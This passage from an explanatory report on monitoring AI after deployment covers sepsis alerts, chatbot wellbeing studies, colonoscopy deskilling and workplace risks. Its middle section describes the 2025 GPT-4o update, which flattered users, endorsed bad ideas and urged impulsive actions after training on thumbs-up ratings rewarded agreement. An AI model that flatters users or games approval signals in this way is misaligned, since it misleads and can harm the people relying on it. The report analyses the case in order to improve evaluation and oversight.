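The same definition leaves out some of the worst failures. If staff are reassured by the lack of an alert, and a patient with sepsis dies without ever getting antibiotics, the study would not count that patient as a missed case. To find such patients, clinicians would have to read the charts of people who died or deteriorated without an alert, along with a random sample of other unflagged patients.

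### When a harmful model looks accurate

A model can also harm patients in a way that makes its predictions come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to spare people with end-stage cancer from needless radiotherapy. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most.

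Invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's measured accuracy improves. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the change had gone well. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme assumptions about the treatment.

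Retraining a model on outcomes it influenced can perpetuate the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. A stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure scores 9%, is refused the machine and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. The machines may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital couldn't find out because it no longer uses them on these patients.

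Hospitals also check a model's calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk go on to have the predicted outcome. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not helped patients. If using the model had helped the patients given a 30% risk, fewer than 30% of them would have had that outcome. So either the model didn't change who got treated, or the treatment made no difference.

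The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. On a real ward, where doctors already treated some patients and not others, a rise or fall in the AUC alone doesn't show whether the model is helping. The radiotherapy example still shows that a model can be accurate without being safe.

### What a comparison group adds

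A hospital has to monitor what happens to patients as well as whether the predictions were right. For a sepsis alarm, it has to track deaths, transfers to intensive care and the time until patients get antibiotics. It also has to count antibiotics given to people who did not need them and check for secondary harm, such as longer waits for other patients while nurses answer false alarms.

Comparing outcomes before and after the alarm's introduction is the easiest method, but it can mislead. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking out for sepsis tend to record milder cases, which can lower the death rate among recorded cases even if care hasn't improved.

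Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients died before the alarm was introduced. Afterwards, staff record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 100 milder cases, of whom 5 die. Deaths are now 25 out of 200, and the odds of dying have fallen by 43%, although the alarm has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this error, but a mild flu season or a new antibiotic policy in the same year could still distort the comparison.

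A comparison group deals with both problems. The hospital could calculate scores on every ward but show alerts on only a randomly chosen half. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 flagged patients would get worse on the wards without alerts, compared with 30 on the wards with them. The hospital could judge the alarm's accuracy from the 60 and its benefit from the difference of 30. With the radiotherapy policy, the same design would reveal the 20 extra deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend trials that randomly assign groups of staff or whole units.

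Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Some clinicians would also object to withholding an alarm from half their patients, though that objection is strong only once there is good evidence that the alarm saves lives. Trials also get harder to run once staff rely on the system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position could still move its wards to the new version on randomly chosen dates and use the wards still waiting as the comparison group.

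Few hospitals or vendors seem to have plans for even the simpler checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release. Hospitals also commonly install sepsis models before testing them on their own patients. The original Epic model had been available for about three years before researchers at one of the hospitals using it, rather than Epic, published the Michigan results.

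## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Companies that run apps routinely use randomly chosen comparison groups, which hospitals struggle to arrange. In April 2025, the US company OpenAI used them to test an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company withdrew it within days for being sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's later and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

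### How flattery entered the training

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

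This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately gave no warning.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a simpler explanation from OpenAI staff, who blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

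### Four checks and no test for sycophancy

| Check before release | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using fixed sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Whether the model seems helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
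| Trial on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's written rules for its models. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The two sources disagree about how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI had to weigh the doubts of a few experienced people against good test scores and happy users. It chose to release the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

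### Why users preferred the worse version

An A/B test compares two versions online and works like a randomised trial. Software randomly assigns each user to the old version or the new one. With enough users, any large difference in results between the groups probably comes from the version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in April, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return each day.

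That result was probably accurate, but it measured only what users thought at the time. Suppose 1,000 people ask each version whether to leave their jobs for a weak business idea. The old version raises doubts, and 600 people approve of its answer. The new version praises the idea, and 750 approve, so the test shows a gain of 15 percentage points. If 50 people then follow the advice and lose their savings, the losses come months after the test has ended.

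The test also shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings for both, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in each.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, rated its answers 9% higher. Sycophancy could also harm the friend or relative who gets no apology, and ratings can miss this harm because that person doesn't rate the chatbot.

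Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

A longer test would correct some of the error. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk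 to about 4 points. At that rate, about 0.36 points a session, it would have closed after about 12 more.

But even a long test might not correct the error if it only counts how many people return. Users of the warmer versions became sadder about conversations ending, even as they found the chatbot less engaging. They might come back every day, and a company that tracked daily use would record this as success. After the April update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure than a quick rating, but OpenAI would still need to ask users how their lives were going.

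### Five days to reverse, months to repair

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

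The rollback was fast, largely because the fault was obvious and OpenAI still had a working older version. OpenAI described that version, from late March, as more balanced. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the late-March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

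Another warning had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. Users could easily spot a sudden change, but the milder flattery that had built up over several updates lasted for months.

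### Behaviour as a reason to block a release

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even if an A/B test looked good. The promise directly addresses the April decision but sets no threshold, so managers must still be willing to delay a product that users like when a few colleagues have doubts.

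The company also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers could try a version before its release and comment on it. An alpha phase might have caught the April fault, because users who chose to write about ChatGPT disliked the update, even though those assigned to it in an A/B test had liked it. But volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, such as someone who is losing touch with reality and welcomes the chatbot's agreement.

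OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy as one of the model's main improvements. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

The commercial pressure remained. That same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

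### How companies and researchers measure it in 2026

Cheng and colleagues measure sycophancy by how often a model endorses what a user has done or plans to do. They put the same questions to 11 models and use a separate model to label each answer as affirming the action, not affirming it, or neither. The endorsement rate is the share of affirming answers, leaving out those labeled neither. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

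A developer can run this test before every release, at little cost and without exposing anyone to the new version. It misses less obvious forms of agreement, such as helping with a bad plan without comment. A developer could also push the score too low, since a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect result. The test therefore needs matching cases in which the user is right.

OpenAI's published tests in 2026 focus on difficult conversations. The company built tests for GPT-5.6 from the kinds of real conversation in which its earlier models had not given ideal answers. For that model's August update, it also used simulated users who try to provoke bad replies about mental health, and reported separate tests for users under 18. Simulated users are sensible because some faults emerge only over many messages. A psychiatrist who had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o told Hill and Valentino-DeVries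 that GPT-5 was better but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

Hard tests are useful for comparing versions, but they don't measure how often ordinary users receive a bad answer, so a company also has to examine real use. Sharma and colleagues had software rate 1.5 million Claude conversations and summarise the patterns without showing researchers the raw text. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the increase may only reflect a change in which users sent ratings.

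Privacy rules limited that analysis to single conversations. It could find an alarming exchange, but not someone who had 200 harmless conversations and gradually stopped seeing friends. Finding such cumulative harm requires following people over time.

### A month of daily use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a study before the April update. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

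The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires. The table shows how each outcome differed at the end of the month for people whose daily use was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 0.03 higher |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 0.05 lower |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 0.10 higher |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1–5 | 0.04 higher |

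These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. A difference of 0.03 in loneliness scores is about 4% of their standard deviation at the start of the study, which was 0.77. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user spent 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every day.

The link with heavy use doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may feel lonelier and also turn to the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened during the month. To test the effect of heavy use, they would have had to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot for longer.

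Random assignment allows a fair comparison between types of chatbot and conversation, but not between using a chatbot and going without, because every participant used ChatGPT. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but these changes might have come from the holidays or the season. People who dropped out, or whom the researchers excluded for missing several days in a row, may also have fared differently from the 39% who remained.

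### Newer and longer studies

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) adds the missing comparison group. For three weeks, some participants spent at least 10 minutes a day with a companion chatbot while others played word games. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which is some evidence against the fear that chatbots quickly replace people.

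Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month with the warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health on average, but an average can miss effects on a minority. In their trial, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing more distressed at parting from it, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the warmer version also discussed personal matters. These are early signs of attachment in the general population, and most people who showed them may never come to harm.

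In the longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, and followed up with 439 of them an average of 12 months later. People who kept up more intense use, companionship or personal disclosure had lower wellbeing at the end, after adjusting for their wellbeing at the start.

The researchers suggest that chatbots displace time with other people. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations from displaced time, which is very small.

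The order of events is also uncertain, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. Unhappy people may withdraw from friends and then talk to a chatbot more. The study had no comparison group of people without a chatbot, and 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. The study covers a more realistic period than the four-week trials but provides weaker evidence about cause.

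### Tiny rates among 800 million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many weekly users showed signs of serious distress or strong attachment to ChatGPT. The percentages in the table come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
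|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

At a rate of 0.07%, or seven people in 10,000, a clinic with 1,000 patients might see no cases in a given week, while ChatGPT would have more than half a million. Rare harms therefore matter far more in a product of this size than in a small pilot, where they may not appear at all, as Utah's prescription trial showed.

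Adding up the three rows would count some users more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. These are weekly figures, so the number over a year would be higher if different people were in distress each week.

The estimates depend heavily on the software that detects such conversations. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that it misses fewer real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. Missed cases would instead lower the estimate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

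### Whether the chatbot caused the distress

Like the safety concerns in Therabot's trial, these figures can't show whether the chatbot caused, worsened or relieved anyone's distress. Some people turn to ChatGPT because they are already distressed. It might push one user deeper into a delusion and persuade another to see a doctor, and the figures would count both the same way. They do show how many people may depend on ChatGPT responding well, whatever caused their distress.

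Individual cases raise stronger suspicions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Transcripts can show a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but these cases are not enough to tell how many crises would have happened without the chatbot, or how many it prevented.

OpenAI already had a good tool for investigating cause. In an A/B test, chance decides who gets which version, so a higher rate of distress in one group would be evidence that its version was responsible. Suppose 0.07% of users of the old version show signs of psychosis or mania, and the new version raises this by a fifth, to 0.084%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is about

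7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.00084) ÷ (0.00084 − 0.0007)² ≈ 616,000.

The two groups together would have made up about 0.25% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI would have needed only about 34,000 people per group to detect a doubling of the rate. But it would have had to look for distress as well as approval, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

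## Loss of skill and other effects on the people who use the system

Employees can be pleased with an AI system that is doing them some harm, as ChatGPT's users were in April 2025. For example, doctors who rely on software to spot growths in the bowel may get worse at spotting them unaided, which researchers call deskilling. This matters if the software breaks down or makes a mistake that the doctor is supposed to catch.

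The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares detection rates before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The software analyses the camera's video and marks possible growths on the screen. The centres belonged to a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The main analysis covers only examinations without AI.

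The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months or so before their centres introduced the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the launch, while doctors were getting used to the software.

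The rate of finding adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and other differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). Starting from 28.4%, that corresponds to a rate of about 21%, with an interval of 17% to 26%. Some fall is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

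### Whether the AI caused it

The trial's dates determined which patients had AI on a given day, but not which patients came before or after the launch, so any other change that winter could have lowered the rate.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since a difference this large would arise less than one time in 100 if nothing had changed. But about two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women may have had an unusually good autumn, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the largest falls could be a return to normal after unusually high rates.

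The six-point fall in adenoma detection is probably not due to patients' ages alone, though a critic told Michigan Public (2025) that age might explain it. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points for age alone to produce the fall. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the researchers adjusted for age.

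Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did, because the study didn't count the screening examinations they no longer had to do.

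The same event could have changed the patient mix in ways that age and sex don't capture. If half the later patients were newcomers from the waiting list, a detection rate of 16% among them would explain the entire fall. That is close to the rate for people under 60, so the newcomers would have had to be at unusually low risk. A smaller difference in risk could still explain part of the fall, but it would be hard to detect because the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

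The results on AI days also raise doubts about whether loss of skill explains the decline. In those same months the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on, still below the original 28.4%. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, enough to lift 28.4% to 34%. Different patients or a heavier schedule would have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. Loss of skill could also have lowered both rates, but only if the software no longer made up for it. This evidence isn't decisive, because many studies of ordinary practice have found no benefit from such software.

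*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a further objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, much like the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, so it hardly counts against the finding. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was unchanged at about 0.06. This is more reassuring because these growths are the most dangerous, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

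Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably does one part for them. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

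### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and afterwards were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than at the start.

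Both studies can be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on some days and not others. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully without it, and this effect might fade once the software is gone for good. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

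*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, though three years of added experience could have hidden some loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI, since patients were not assigned to rooms at random.

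Experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence of cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to an AI assistant after 10–15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Such a quick change looks more like reduced effort than lost ability. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the rest, but this was a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an old skill.

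There is therefore fairly good evidence that people try less hard just after AI is taken away, but much weaker evidence that experts permanently lose what they know. Either effect could harm a patient examined on a day without AI.

### What AI-assisted results would have hidden

The Polish centres' figures lead to very different conclusions depending on which two a manager compares.

| Comparison | Adenoma detection rate | What a manager might conclude |
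|---|---|---|
| After the launch: without AI and with it | 22.4% and 25.3% | The AI helps |
| Before the launch, and with AI afterwards | 28.4% and 25.3% | A small fall, possibly due to chance |
| Without AI: before and after the launch | 28.4% and 22.4% | Doctors find less on their own |

If the centres had used AI every day, only the middle comparison would have been possible. Most trials make the first comparison, and Budzyń and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the group without AI already depend on it.

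People can get good results with AI even as they lose skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a randomised rollout at US veterans' hospitals covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. This is strong evidence that the software helps doctors find more adenomas. But the data did not show which examinations had used it, so they can't be used to measure how well the doctors would now do without it. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, regards deskilling as an open question.

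People's performance with AI can be a poor guide to their performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people were slower without AI later on than their speed with it had suggested.

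### Sessions without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. To measure loss of skill with these sessions, hospitals need a baseline from before the launch and should choose the days at random. Otherwise managers may switch the AI off on quiet days, when doctors have more time for each case.

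Detecting a fall like the Polish one takes a lot of examinations. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each period is about

7.84 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820.

After the launch, the four centres together performed about 460 diagnostic examinations a month. They would need about 18 months to perform 820 examinations without the AI if it were off one day in ten, or about nine months if it were off one day in five. A single doctor would take far longer, so the results would describe the group and not any individual.

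Patients on those days would miss any benefit from the AI. If it helped as much as in the veterans' hospitals, where the two groups of sites differed by about 4.9 percentage points, about 40 of the 820 patients would have an adenoma missed that doctors would have found with the AI. Most adenomas never become cancer, but a hospital should still weigh this harm. It could instead test doctors on recorded examinations, which would put no one at risk. However, the doctors would know they were being tested, so the test might miss lapses of attention that happen in ordinary work.

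Sessions without AI show whether unaided performance has changed, but not why. To distinguish the AI's effect from that of a change in patients or workload, a hospital group could introduce the AI at its sites in random order, as with the sepsis alarm, and compare unaided performance at sites that have it with performance at sites that don't yet.

### The UK government's list of hidden risks

Office workers may be affected in ways that are harder to count than missed adenomas. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) tries to anticipate such effects. It grew out of Assist, a generative AI tool that helps UK government communications staff with tasks such as drafting plans and summarising documents. Assist began as a pilot in November 2023 and has since spread to more than 200 government organisations. The toolkit sorts the risks into six categories:

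- quality assurance: people use inaccurate or mediocre output in their work
- task-tool mismatch: people use the tool for something it does badly
- perceptions, emotions and signalling: staff fear for their jobs, or the public loses trust
- workflow and organisational challenges: the tool adds work, tires people or erodes their skills
- ethics: use of the tool leads to discrimination or breaks other ethical or legal standards
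- human connection and technological overreliance: the tool replaces people where people are needed

The team took a random sample of users' early prompts to Assist and asked how each kind of use could go wrong. It also drew on existing lists of AI risks and consulted people in the public, private and charitable sectors. The team came up with more than 100 hypothetical risks for Assist, then cut them to 33 in workshops by judging how likely and severe each was. It had evidence of how people used the tool, but the harms were informed guesses. The toolkit says the team later demoted some risks that did not seem to have materialised, but gives no figures.

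The paper's main examples are explicitly hypothetical. Marco's employer automates all his easy tasks, and without those breaks from demanding work he becomes mentally exhausted and less productive. Nithya, in a hurry, copies AI-generated research into a briefing after a quick look, and colleagues spread the errors. Sarah has to check the scores an AI gives job applicants, but she finds them all plausible and changes none.

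The toolkit offers no study to support Marco's case, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Nithya's case has some indirect support from a survey cited in the toolkit, in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Sarah's token review has more support. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected help from software. The toolkit cites research on judges and bail algorithms, which suggests that people often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm, but Sarah's failure was different because she did not intervene.

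### What an employer can measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI | Few overrides may mean that the AI is good |
| Checking time | Output that nobody could have read properly | An open document is not proof that someone is reading it |
| Unassisted performance | Loss of skill or effort | Small samples, and different tasks on different days |
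| Workload | Tiredness, or checking that takes longer than the AI saves | Other changes at work |
| Confidential reports | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Silence may mean fear |

An employer can learn little from how often a reviewer overrides the AI without an independent judgment for comparison. Suppose Sarah reviews 200 of the AI's scores and changes two. A colleague then scores a random 50 of the same applications without seeing the AI's scores, and disagrees substantially with the AI on eight. At that rate, Sarah would have disputed about 32 of the 200, so she is probably not reviewing them properly. Since the judges' overrides often made things worse, the employer should also check who was right when a reviewer and the AI disagreed.

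Checking time is useful mainly for identifying cases where a proper check was impossible. If Nithya's briefing contains 20 factual claims and goes out six minutes after the AI wrote it, she had at most 18 seconds on average to check each one. But if managers set a minimum time, staff can leave the document open while they do something else. Checking time also offsets the time the tool saves. If a draft saves an hour but takes 70 minutes to check, the job takes ten minutes longer, and a count of drafts produced would not show this.

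To check how well staff work without AI, an office could have them occasionally do an ordinary task without it and have the results marked by someone who doesn't know which tasks those were. Asking staff how well they work alone is not enough. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors*, people who had used AI rated their own success in an unassisted round higher than people who had never had it did, although they did not reliably perform better.

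Marco's employer could also test whether automation explains his fatigue. It could give the same short questionnaire on tiredness to teams before and after automation, and to teams still waiting for it, and keep records of overtime and the mix of easy and difficult tasks. If tiredness rises only in the automated teams, he may need some of his simple tasks back.

The Assist team uses several of these methods. It tracks logins, adds questions about the tool to staff surveys and gives each member one category of risk to watch. The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what members have noticed. The toolkit also recommends hearing from people who do not use the tool. They may include the people it served worst, who have since stopped using it.

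Confidential reports are most useful where staff have a reason to keep quiet. In another of the toolkit's thought experiments, a manager called Robert cuts his team because he expects AI to replace the work, and the remaining staff are overstretched but too afraid to object. They wouldn't fill in a form that goes to Robert, so reports need to reach someone outside his line of management. In a team of four, people can work out who wrote even an unsigned complaint, so the person who receives it may have to combine it with reports from other teams before passing anything on.

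## A monitoring plan worked through with numbers

Spot checks and confidential reports are most useful if an organisation plans them before it switches a system on. Suppose a city council receives 2,000 housing-benefit claims a month, which staff currently sort, and wants a tool to do the sorting. The tool marks each claim "pay" or "check". The council pays the "pay" claims within days and holds the "check" claims for about three weeks while an officer looks for errors. The council and all its figures are invented.

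The harm that worries the council most is wrongful delay, which happens when it holds a valid claim for checks. Staff wrongfully delay 5% of claims, or 100 a month. The council decides not to accept a rise to 7%, which would delay another 40 households a month.

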